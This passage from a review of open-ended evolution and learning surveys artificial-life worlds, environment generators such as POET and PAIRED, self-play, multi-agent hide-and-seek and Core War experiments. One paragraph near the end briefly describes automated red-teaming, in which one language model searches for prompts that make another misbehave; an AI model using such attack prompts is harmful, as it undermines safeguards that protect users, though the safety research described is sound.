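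To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to see each other, so that only the original floor and borders could match. They altered ten runs this way and left ten others unchanged, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. The population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs, about 3.4 times as much in one version of the world and about 2.5 times as much in another. Variation in paths measures the breadth of behaviour, so it can't show whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end.

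In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied the first condition and then removed it, across 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions. The planting rule sorts the pixels of the body and the ground into eight colours, then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of the ground. Suppose a body is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 60% magenta, 20% blue and 20% white. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0.6. This creature can plant under the moderate criterion, which requires a total below 1, but not under the strict one, which requires a total below 0.4. The forgiving criterion requires a total below 2, which rules out only ground that has no colour in common with the body.

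| Criterion | Runs | Colour mix that body and ground must share | Colour categories visited, out of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | more than 80% | 51 | hardly any change |
| Moderate | 20 | more than 50% | 178.5 | steady, coherent change |
| Forgiving | 10 | any at all | 216 | widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | none | 216 | chaos, then stagnation |

In the runs without a criterion, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. Colours varied widely at first, but the population gradually lost the ability to plant, and crashing into walls became common. Eventually no creature tried to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded. The forgiving criterion required very little colour matching, so the worlds that had it probably kept going mainly because it also required a creature to move away from its birthplace and then plant.

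The forgiving runs filled all 216 colour categories, so we can't tell from the colour count whether they would have kept innovating. Neither paper removed the third or fourth condition. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018), a dissertation built around Chromaria, presents its experiments as the first systematic test of such a framework in an artificial world.

### A larger space of possibilities

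Chromaria's creatures differ in colour, shape and movement, all of which an observer could have named before the first run. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes this kind of novelty from novelty that requires the observer to change the description of the world. If a simulated animal evolves limbs of a new length, the novelty is *exploratory*, because the existing description already covers it. If legs appear where animals had only slithered, the novelty is *expansive*, because the description needs a new entry, but one that fits the existing concept of moving over land. If an animal flies for the first time, the novelty is *transformational*, because it needs a new concept.

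Exploratory novelty can last a very long time. Taylor points out that a fixed space may be too large for evolution to visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. Avida has about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and each population in the 2003 experiment tried only tens of millions of them. But the size of this space didn't help once a population had all nine functions, because the world had no reward for a tenth.

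According to Taylor, most of the theory that artificial life researchers draw on about how creatures develop, compete and reproduce applies only to exploratory novelty. To get the other kinds, a designer has to look at the simulated world's building blocks and physics. It helps if components have effects in more than one domain and if they can combine into wholes that do what no part does alone. Feathers are a likely example of the first, since they probably kept animals warm before any of them flew. A genome that can grow without limit is not enough, because the extra genes must be able to specify new kinds of trait.

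This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to list in advance what creatures in a world might do. Exploratory novelty may produce far too many possibilities to list, but the observer knows which quantities can vary. Expansive and transformational novelty involve quantities that were not on the observer's original list.

### Letting a model look for worlds

Designers have mostly chosen the physics of their simulated worlds by intuition. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, for part of this job. The model, CLIP, converts pictures into lists of numbers, and pictures that people find similar get similar numbers. For each frame of a simulation, the program finds the earlier frame that most resembles it. A world scores well if these closest matches are, on average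 over the run, still quite different from the frames they are matched to.

Kumar and colleagues scored every member of a family of grid worlds that includes Conway's Game of Life. In these worlds, a cell's next state depends on whether it is alive now and on how many of its eight neighbours are. That gives 2 × 9 = 18 yes-or-no choices, and therefore 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible worlds. The Game of Life, long admired for its variety, scored in the top 5%. The researchers did not run this search on Boids, which simulates flocking, or on Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life, because novelty seemed hard to sustain in either in early experiments.

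The score is a useful filter, but it covers only what a world looks like over a limited run. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) added a second model, Gemma 3, to set the direction of the search. Gemma was given a video of a Lenia world and generated a description of what the world should become next. The program then adjusted the world to match, and this repeated for eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts. When each world had to match only the newest description, its novelty score rose by an average of 0.009 (error 0.004), from an average level of about 0.05. When it had to match the whole sequence of descriptions, the score rose by 0.002, which is within the error. In one sequence that started from "a flower", Gemma's last four descriptions were all "fragment".

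These gains are small, but this version of Gemma has only about four billion parameters, so its repetitions are weak evidence about what today's much stronger models would propose. The approach also gives a reason to question Soros and Stanley's second condition, that creatures must create the new opportunities. They assumed this because no human designer could keep creating them, but a model that could propose new ones indefinitely would be another possible source.

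*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulates cultures instead of creatures and finds a threshold beyond which complexity keeps growing. This growth is most likely when chance plays a large part, but a smaller one than deterministic forces, which resembles the middle ground between order and chaos in Chromaria. The paper counts a run as open-ended if it lasted 10,000 generations or if complexity reached the simulation's upper limit of 10,000.

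### Are the conditions necessary, or sufficient?

None of the four conditions is necessary for open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues' formulas define it, since the randomly flipping lamp satisfies the formulas without containing any creatures. The conditions are more likely to be necessary for evolution to keep innovating.

The need for new opportunities has the broadest support. Innovation suffered in Chromaria when creatures could not create them, and in Avida when parasites stopped responding to their hosts. These experiments don't establish that the opportunities must come from creatures. Lenski's team wrote a list of opportunities by hand, and innovation continued until the list ran out, so an algorithm that kept extending the list might work as well as creatures do.

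The evidence that a world needs a minimal criterion is strong in Chromaria, where all ten runs without one stagnated, but it comes only from that world. Room to grow is necessary almost by definition if complexity is to rise forever. *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (2020) offers some related evidence from 39 variants of the Game of Life, where open-ended evolution occurred in exactly those whose rules produced growth. In practice, a generous cap on complexity may be enough. Chromaria's creatures have brains with at most 30,448 connections, which Soros and Stanley considered ample for their runs.

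The condition that creatures make their own choices looks weakest. Soros and Stanley's argument for it leaves out chance. A dandelion seed does not choose where it lands, and nothing with foresight chooses for it, but enough seeds land in good places. Chance also determined which parasites met which hosts in Zaman's experiment, and the hosts still evolved EQU. The experiment shows that random encounters can drive a good deal of innovation, though it is not a clean counterexample because it levelled off.

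Soros and Stanley left open whether their four conditions are sufficient, but they did say that nature should satisfy any credible list and that every artificial system built so far should probably fail it. They report that Chromaria meets all four conditions but shows only hints of open-ended evolution. Chromaria may need to run for much longer, but more likely the list is incomplete, as earlier lists were. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) offers a rival list of five requirements, and *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) observes that researchers keep having to refine their proposed conditions as new evidence appears. The obvious gap in Soros and Stanley's list, which Taylor's distinction exposes, is that it includes almost nothing about the physics of the world. Chromaria's creatures may keep finding new colours and new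 routes for as long as the program runs, but its rules give them no way to eat each other, build anything or fly.

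## Does inventing new environments alongside the learner remove the ceiling?

The creatures in Chromaria could create opportunities for each other only by adding colours to the ground. An *environment generator* is an algorithm that creates new training environments directly, usually in response to what the learner can already do. If a fixed world runs out of things to discover, a generator that keeps changing the world might let the learner go on discovering forever.

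The generator has to avoid tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from. It is also limited to environments it can express in its *environment encoding*, the form in which it writes them. This may be a short list of numbers or a whole programming language.

### Mazes and robots that evolve together

In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced *minimal criterion coevolution*, which evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of simulated robots. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one robot solves it. In a single run, the mazes grew more complex and the robots kept solving them.

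Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) to fix two weaknesses they saw in this method. Once a robot has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve the maze better. The method also deletes any maze that no current robot can solve, even if a robot could learn to solve it with a little practice.

### One cycle of POET

POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses and trains a separate two-legged walker for each. A small neural network with about 2,800 adjustable numbers controls the motors in each walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when its walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

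The first course is flat and the first network is random. POET then repeats three steps:

1. It creates courses. Once a walker scores 200, POET may copy its course with random changes, such as adding stumps up to 0.4 units high or making the tallest stumps 0.2 units higher. The walker tries each copy. POET discards the copy if the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and favours the remaining copies that differ most from earlier courses.
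2. It trains the walkers. For each course, POET tests 512 slightly different versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the versions that did best.
3. It tries transfers. Each walker regularly gets a chance on the other courses. If it beats the resident walker there, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of it takes over.

When the population exceeds its limit, POET retires the oldest courses.

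In one POET run, training on a course with stumps produced a better walker for flat ground. The walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a copy of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the walker kept stumbling over them. After several hundred iterations of training, this copy had learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tested it on the flat course, where it replaced the shuffler and went on to score 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the original shuffler for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it reached only 309.

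### Could the walkers have learned the hard courses directly?

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved. They used POET's training method and made five attempts at each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps.

| Course | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hills | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
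| Steep staircase | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

The new walkers typically moved forward a little and then froze in front of an obstacle. Freezing avoided the 100-point penalty for falling, so small changes to the network made the score worse. This is the same kind of trap as the dead ends in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

A second control gave the walkers a conventional curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles until they matched one of POET's courses. These walkers often managed the easiest of the target courses but fell well short on the harder ones. In a third control, Wang and colleagues ran POET three times without transfers. It never solved a course in the hardest category, which combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. The full POET solved such courses in all three runs.

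These controls are good evidence that the route to a hard course can pass through other courses, and that nobody would know in advance which ones. They don't show that POET is better at solving hard courses in general, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses POET had already solved. POET might do badly on a course somebody else picked, and Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee reaching any particular target. The curriculum control also got only as much training as POET had spent along the target course's line of descent, which leaves out POET's work on other branches.

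### Judging a course by how it ranks the walkers

The original POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights, and used the same numbers to measure how different two courses were. This limited what it could create, and using POET for anything other than obstacle courses would require a new measure of difference.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced this with a measure that ignores what a course looks like and considers only how it ranks the walkers. Every current and past walker tries the course. The program limits very high and very low scores, since they indicate only that a walker has mastered the course or is hopeless at it. It then converts the order of the scores into evenly spaced numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. Here is a made-up example with three walkers, where C walks with one leg raised:

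| Course | A's score | B's score | C's score | Ranks of A, B and C as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 290 | 250 | 200 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Slightly rough | 240 | 210 | 120 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 110 | 220 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The rough course is harder than the flat one but ranks the walkers in the same order, so the distance between them is 0. The stumps reverse the order, because C's odd gait is wasteful on flat ground but helps C lift its foot over obstacles. The distance between the flat course and the stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, as in novelty search with k = 5.

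With this measure, the researchers no longer had to describe courses by their obstacles, so they could use a richer encoding. In Enhanced POET, a second small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The landscapes start out flat or gently sloping, and as mutations add nodes and connections to this network, they can become as intricate as the network allows.

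### Two curves

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the system was still innovating. They counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker the run had produced so far, and that some walker later solved. The second condition keeps impossible courses out of the count.

They ran the old and new versions five times each, for 60,000 iterations. A run of the new version took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two counts rose at a similar rate at first, but the old version's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The new version's count was still rising at the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

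Wang and colleagues attribute the old version's plateau to its encoding, which *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) also describes as allowing only a limited number of distinct environments. In runs with stumps, gaps and rough ground, the step sizes and upper limits allowed at most 351 ranges of stump height and 351 of gap width, or about 123,000 combinations. Roughness varied continuously, so the number of courses had no strict limit, but many would have been nearly identical or far too hard.

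The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the richer encoding, because the new version also had a new measure of novelty and a stricter rule for transfers. But Wang and colleagues also tested each of these changes on the old encoding. Neither change made POET's courses more varied or difficult, though the new measure took about 82% more computation and the stricter rule about 20% less. The richer encoding therefore probably explains most of the difference between the curves.

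The new curve is less impressive as evidence of endless novelty. It counts courses without recording how much each differs from earlier ones, so it could keep rising while the differences shrink. The new encoding can draw an enormous variety of ground, but nothing else. Each position has a single height, so there are no tunnels or overhangs, and nothing moves except the walker. In Taylor's terms, this is exploratory novelty. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten eventually, once there are no new courses that their walker could physically cross.

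### Paying for the gap between two learners

POET's designers chose by hand the thresholds for what counts as too easy or too hard. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) offers an alternative, PAIRED, which trains a generator alongside two learners: a protagonist, which the researchers care about, and an antagonist allied with the generator. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This gap estimates *regret*, the amount by which the protagonist falls short of the best possible strategy.

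Suppose the tasks are mazes, and a learner's score is the fraction of its attempts that reach the goal. The last column shows the protagonist's failure rate, which a simpler generator would receive as its reward.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Generator's reward for the gap | Generator's reward for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
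| Goal behind two corners | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the generator is rewarded when the protagonist fails, it will wall in the goal, and the protagonist will learn nothing. Rewarding it for the gap instead favours the third maze, which is difficult but demonstrably possible. Once the protagonist succeeds there 80% of the time, the reward drops to 0.1, and the generator has to look for another weakness. In the experiments, learners trained this way developed more complex behaviour and did better in unfamiliar environments than learners trained on random environments or against a generator rewarded for their failures.

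Regret can keep tasks at the right level, but it depends on what the stronger learner can solve. If a maze has a solution that neither learner can find, both score 0, and the generator gets no more reward than it would for a maze with no solution. The system may therefore stop producing harder mazes while many solvable ones remain. Even perfect learners would reach a limit, because regret is zero for every maze in the encoding once the protagonist plays them all optimally.

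### Twenty-five billion tasks

DeepMind instead sought variety by building a very large space of tasks in advance. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. An XLand task combines a game, which sets the goals, with a landscape and sometimes other players. The games range from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and the program can gradually change the landscapes to pose new physical challenges.

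*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes XLand 2.0 and AdA, the agent that trained in it. XLand 2.0 adds *production rules*, which can turn objects into other objects, for example when two of them touch. A task may hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. AdA often gets several attempts at one task. The world resets between attempts but AdA's memory does not, so it can use an early attempt to find out what the objects do and a later one to reach the goal.

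Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AdA as the artifacts. An observer who watches each version try tasks outside its training sees new abilities appear over time. Their order makes some sense to the observer, because training favours the tasks from which AdA can currently learn most. But after about a month, new abilities become scarcer.

AdA had 25 billion task variants, which would take almost 800 years to try at one per second. But two tasks can differ only in the position of a wall and require exactly the same skill, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of how many different things there are to learn. Avida's vast space of programs had the same problem.

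Hughes and colleagues blame both the task space and the size of AdA's neural network. Network size probably matters more for AdA than for POET, because POET trains a separate network for each course and can keep old skills in old walkers. In one run of Enhanced POET, few walkers could solve many courses besides their own, including earlier ones. AdA has to fit everything it learns into one network. Adding tasks will help such a network only while it has room for the skills they involve, and enlarging it will help only while it can still learn new skills from the tasks.

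### Environments written as code

A generator that writes computer programs has a much richer encoding than one that adjusts stump heights. In principle, a program can describe any environment that a computer can simulate. Language models have made this practical, because they can write working programs and roughly predict what people would find interesting. OMNI-EPIC, an early system of this kind, uses language models to program new environments and to judge whether they are interesting enough to keep.

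In 2026, several groups combined such generators with learners that improve in response. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the strategies as Python programs. In each round, the model proposes several new strategies for the latest environment, and COvolve keeps the best one. The model then proposes several changes to the environment, and COvolve keeps the version in which the existing strategies do worst.

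A strategy that suits the latest environment may fail in earlier ones. COvolve therefore keeps all its strategies and chooses among them at random, with probabilities that make the lowest average success rate across environments as high as possible. Suppose an old strategy succeeds 90% of the time in environment 1 and 30% in environment 2, while a new one succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. The new strategy alone has a worst case of 20%. Choosing each strategy half the time gives 55% in both environments, and no other mixture has a better worst case.

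Sygkounas and colleagues tried this with mazes, a disc that steers around obstacles, and simulated city driving. The mazes grew from empty rooms into networks of walls, locked doors and keys, and the roads filled with increasingly erratic drivers and pedestrians. In a town not used in training, the mixture of strategies drove successfully 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the latest strategy alone. The model consistently failed when the researchers asked it to write a strategy for the hardest environment without going through the intermediate ones, which agrees with the results from POET.

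These runs can't show whether COvolve reaches a plateau. Sygkounas and colleagues report one main run for each kind of environment and a second with a different random seed, and they measured success rates instead of counting new kinds of challenge. Their instructions to the model also limit what it can create. The mazes may have at most six doors, the disc's task must always be to reach the goal zone, without added keys or puzzles, and the car always drives around the same loop. These instructions are more restrictive than Python, which could express far more. Some restriction is necessary, though, because a generator that looks for failure would otherwise create impossible environments, which COvolve relies on hand-written checks to exclude.

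### Eight levels of difficulty

*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) describes a platform in which a coding agent called SimCoder builds realistic three-dimensional scenes, such as city streets, in a video game engine. SimCoder can write new tools and save them for later. In tests on nine scenes, this ability raised the average quality score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after a version without it had stopped improving.

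In the co-evolution experiment, the learner was a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, working on navigation tasks. It turned its failures into written rules, such as turning around before exploring if the goal is behind it. When the learner succeeded often enough, SimCoder moved on to tasks with longer routes and more obstacles. The learner's success rate fell at each new level and then recovered. It eventually succeeded in 90% of tasks on a separate navigation test, compared with 72% for a learner trained at one fixed difficulty and 50% for an untrained one.

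The learner kept at a fixed difficulty stopped improving about halfway through its training, so raising the difficulty postponed the plateau. But the researchers had defined only eight levels, and a learner that mastered the eighth would have had no harder level to move on to, however many new streets SimCoder could build. Avida's list of nine functions set the same kind of limit.

### Harder tasks than any model can solve

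In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with 500 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They used language models to make each task harder over 15 generations. A change could lengthen the task, put it in a less common situation or require a less common skill.

Their measure of difficulty adds up how unusual each step is:

D = Σ [−log p(situation) − log p(skill given the situation)]

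With logarithms to base 2, a step that combines a one-in-eight situation with a one-in-four skill adds 3 + 2 = 5 to the total. The probabilities come from general knowledge of how common things are, which the system can look up on the web. They don't depend on any particular learner, so the generator needs no record of the learner's failures. The generator must supply a working solution for every task, and it also checks that doing nothing fails.

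Two language models trained on these tasks for 200 steps and gained 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on a standard test of command-line work. Their best scores were 71.5% and 64.9%. The same models reached 62.9% and 55.1% under a rival method that built new tasks around the learner's failures.

This result seems to conflict with the Avida experiments, in which parasites had the greatest effect when they evolved in response to their hosts. But the learner here still influenced the pace of its training, though not the content, because it moved on to the next task only after succeeding in more than six of eight attempts. The rival method also updated its tasks only every 50 steps. And the researchers measured test scores, which can rise without the learner's behavior becoming more varied.

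Fan and colleagues stopped at 15 generations because they could no longer measure the difference. When each generation could change a large part of a task, the success rates of three strong models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell to zero. Every task still had a working solution, so the tasks had become too hard for the models, not impossible. When each generation could change only one step, success rates fluctuated but stayed above zero, perhaps because the generator kept editing the same step and partly undoing its earlier changes.

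### Where the ceiling goes

| System | What the generator can vary | Length of run | Did novelty level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | a few numbers for each course | 60,000 iterations | yes, after about 20,000 |
| Enhanced POET | the shape of the ground | 60,000 iterations | slowed slightly after 30,000 |
| AdA | 25 billion task variants | more than a month | yes, after about a month |
| COvolve | Python code for a fixed kind of task | one main run per setting, plus a second seed | not measured |
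| SimWorld Studio | scenes at eight levels of difficulty | up to eight levels | not measured |
| Environment Evolution | length, situation and skill | 15 generations, 200 training steps | not measured |

None of these systems has shown that inventing environments removes the ceiling. The two with the simplest fixed sets of tasks, POET and AdA, reached a plateau. Enhanced POET had not reached one by the end of its runs, but its designers expect it to. The three systems from 2026 don't settle the question, because they ran too briefly or measured the wrong thing. They also used models weaker than today's best. When Sygkounas and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the older GPT-4.1, the environments became simpler, so a stronger model might well produce more varied ones.

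A more plausible hypothesis is that the ceiling moves, so removing one limit should allow further innovation until another takes effect. The best evidence for this comes from the encoding. POET's count stopped rising when the encoding offered little new, and kept rising with a richer one. The learner then became the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues attribute the slight slowdown in Enhanced POET to the extra training that harder courses required, and plenty of new courses were still available when it happened. The same thing happened more abruptly to the command-line agents, which faced solvable tasks that they never solved.

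The third possible limit is the judge, meaning whatever decides which environments are worth keeping. Enhanced POET's judge can't distinguish two courses if the walkers rank in the same order on both, even if the courses look completely different to a person. PAIRED's judge overlooks any task that its stronger learner can't do. A language model that judges what is interesting may keep choosing similar environments, much as Gemma kept asking for a "fragment". These are good reasons to expect a limit, but no experiment described here has shown a system reaching a plateau because of its judge. When Wang and colleagues changed the judge on POET's old encoding, the system created the same range of courses as before. The question is difficult to study because researchers need a judge of their own to recognise a plateau. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues,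 2026) reports that methods for checking whether generated environments work correctly are well established, while methods for assessing their diversity and complexity have had much less attention.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth limit. Even when the learner and its environment both change, people have usually fixed the procedure that changes them, such as POET's three steps or the rule for moving up a level. The paper suggests letting the system revise that procedure too. SimCoder does a little of this when it writes its own tools, but its designers still chose the checks for whether a scene is acceptable and, in the navigation experiment, what counts as harder.

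## How much novelty comes from other agents and the things they leave behind?

An environment generator such as POET needs someone to decide what it may change and which changes are worth keeping. Other learners can keep an environment changing without those decisions. When one learner finds a better strategy, the others face a new problem, even though the rules haven't changed.

### Rivals as part of the environment

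*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of Go with only one player. She places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once she finds it she has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones that get in her way, the game becomes one that people have studied for thousands of years.

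Leibo and colleagues call a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other an *autocurriculum*. A learner in an autocurriculum doesn't have to seek novelty. For example, when other drivers clog a commuter's shortcut, she explores only because her old strategy has stopped working.

Cooperation can have the same effect. Farmers who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, until they ruin it. They can prevent this by hiring wardens, but then they have to agree on who pays the wardens and who watches them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that each solution of this kind creates the next problem. This is plausible for human societies, but most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of competition.

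### Playing Go against yourself

In *self-play*, a program plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned this way. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks several moves ahead to find a better move than the network's first choice. The program then trains the network on the resulting games. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to train on.

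AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, sequences of moves that human experts already knew, and later dropped some of them for new variations. In chess, AlphaZero also stopped playing some openings by the end of training that it had played often midway through. Its sacrifices of pieces for better positions surprised human players and influenced professional chess.

This record fits Hughes and colleagues' view that such a program is open-ended for a strong human player. But Go has a finite number of strategies and a best way to play. If both sides ever found it, they could learn nothing more from self-play. That limit may be very far away, but more self-play can't move it because it is fixed by the rules.

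### Six strategies in a game of hide-and-seek

Go players can only place stones, whereas the learning agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) could drag objects and lock them in place. Their simulated physical world contained one to three hiders, one to three seekers, walls, boxes and two ramps. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

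Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned a point for every step in which they were all out of sight and lost a point for every step in which a seeker could see any of them. The seekers were scored the opposite way. Neither team earned points for touching a box or a ramp.

| New strategy | Games played before it appeared |
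|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | from early on |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | about 25 million |
| Seekers climb into the forts using ramps | about 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the final stage because it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. About 270 million games later, the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort. The simulation allowed this because agents could move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it.

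In a variant of the game, the seekers earned points only by eating food, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used their head start, while the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in.

Rivalry also meant the researchers had less need to decide what counted as interesting. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents to seek out situations they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes a great deal when the program counted only box positions, but much less when it counted everything the agents could observe. Novelty search depends on its descriptor in the same way. In hide-and-seek, the researchers didn't have to specify that boxes mattered, because a box is useful to a hider as soon as it blocks a seeker's view.

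The six strategies also depended on the layout of the world and the training method. In a world with randomly placed walls, all six appeared even with one player per team and a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, only four strategies appeared in games with one to three players per team, and only two in games with one player per team. When the researchers trained on much smaller batches of experience, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away.

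Baker and colleagues think this game probably contains no strategies beyond these six. They saw the same sequence in three independent runs, which is good evidence that competition can lead agents to invent several strategies in succession. It is weaker evidence that agents would keep inventing new ones in a richer world, though Baker and colleagues hope so.

### Going round in circles

Rivals can also keep changing without producing anything new. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each learns to beat whatever the other has been playing. One favours rock, so the other switches to paper. The first responds with scissors, the second with rock, and the cycle repeats. Each change helps against the current opponent, but after the first three moves neither player does anything new.

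In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied how common it is for a game's strategies to form cycles, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

The proof gives every strategy a number. Each player spends the opening placing stones on its own half of the board, in an order that encodes its strategy's number. Each half has 180 usable points, which can be filled in more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ orders. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table, and the one it lists as the loser resigns. The table can specify any pattern of wins, including one very long cycle. By the same argument, noughts and crosses, where each player can send about 5.58 bits before the result is settled, has a cycle of at least 47 strategies.

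A cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies is too long for anyone to see it repeat. But these strategies differ only in their numbers and in whom they resign to, so a long series of different winning strategies is poor evidence of invention. The strategies are also very weak, people are unlikely to use them, and the proof doesn't show that a learner would encounter them.

Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies of varying strength from real games, typically about 1,000 per game, to find out where cycles occur. They found few cycles among the weakest and strongest strategies and many in between, a pattern shaped like a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

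A made-up war game shows why cycles, in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, might be most common at middling skill. An early attack beats all-out growth, growth beats heavy defence, and heavy defence beats an early attack. Mediocre players who each know only one of these plans will form a cycle, while an expert can recognise and respond to all three.

Learners can often escape from cycles by facing many opponents at once. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a group of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the group on average. To make the test hard, they chose the weakest strategy that qualified. Small groups cycled in all the real games, but groups above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. No group size worked in the Disc game, an artificial game in which cycling never dies out.

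AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a similar remedy. Zong and colleagues write that the main agents trained against past versions, which kept them from forgetting what they had learned, and against "exploiters" that looked for their weaknesses.

This remedy helps produce strong players, but it doesn't produce endless novelty. If the spinning-top picture is right, rivals in a fixed game either stay in a cycle or climb towards a narrow top where few distinct styles survive. A very large game can postpone either outcome longer than anyone is likely to watch.

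### Rivals that become more alike

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of narrowing in an experiment that used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer. They can overwrite each other's instructions, and the last one running wins.

The experiment starts with one warrior. In the first round, the language model proposes new warriors and changes to existing ones until the search finds a good opponent for the starting warrior. Each later round searches for a warrior that does well in a battle with all the previous winners. Each round uses MAP-Elites, with a grid based on how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it covers.

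Keeping the old winners is meant to prevent cycles, because a warrior that goes back to an old trick still has to face the warrior that defeated that trick. Over many rounds, the winners became better at fighting human-written warriors that they had not met in training. Winners from separate runs also behaved more and more alike.

Warriors that evolved against only one opponent were more specialised. Between them, they could beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but a typical one beat only about 28%. Having to handle many opponents seems to have favoured one general-purpose way of fighting, much as Czarnecki and colleagues' picture would predict. The similarity between runs suggests that they were converging on the same way of fighting, but it doesn't prove that innovation had stopped within each run.

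The method also reduces the pressure to change. It keeps earlier opponents in each new round, which stops the warriors from going round in circles but weakens the effect of each new rival. The newest winner is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of 20 in round 20, so the task changes less and less, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

A defender can push an attacker to keep finding new attacks by disabling the old ones. Zong and colleagues describe a safety training method in which one language model looks for prompts that make another misbehave. The method disables attacks that the first model has already found, so that model has to look for new types instead of settling on a few. This should help as long as there are new types to find.

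### Inventions that stay in the world

Leibo and colleagues think people avoid endless cycles because human culture has an exceptionally long memory. Much of that memory is stored outside people's heads. For example, a person who has never thought about wheels can see one on a cart and use it to build a pulley.

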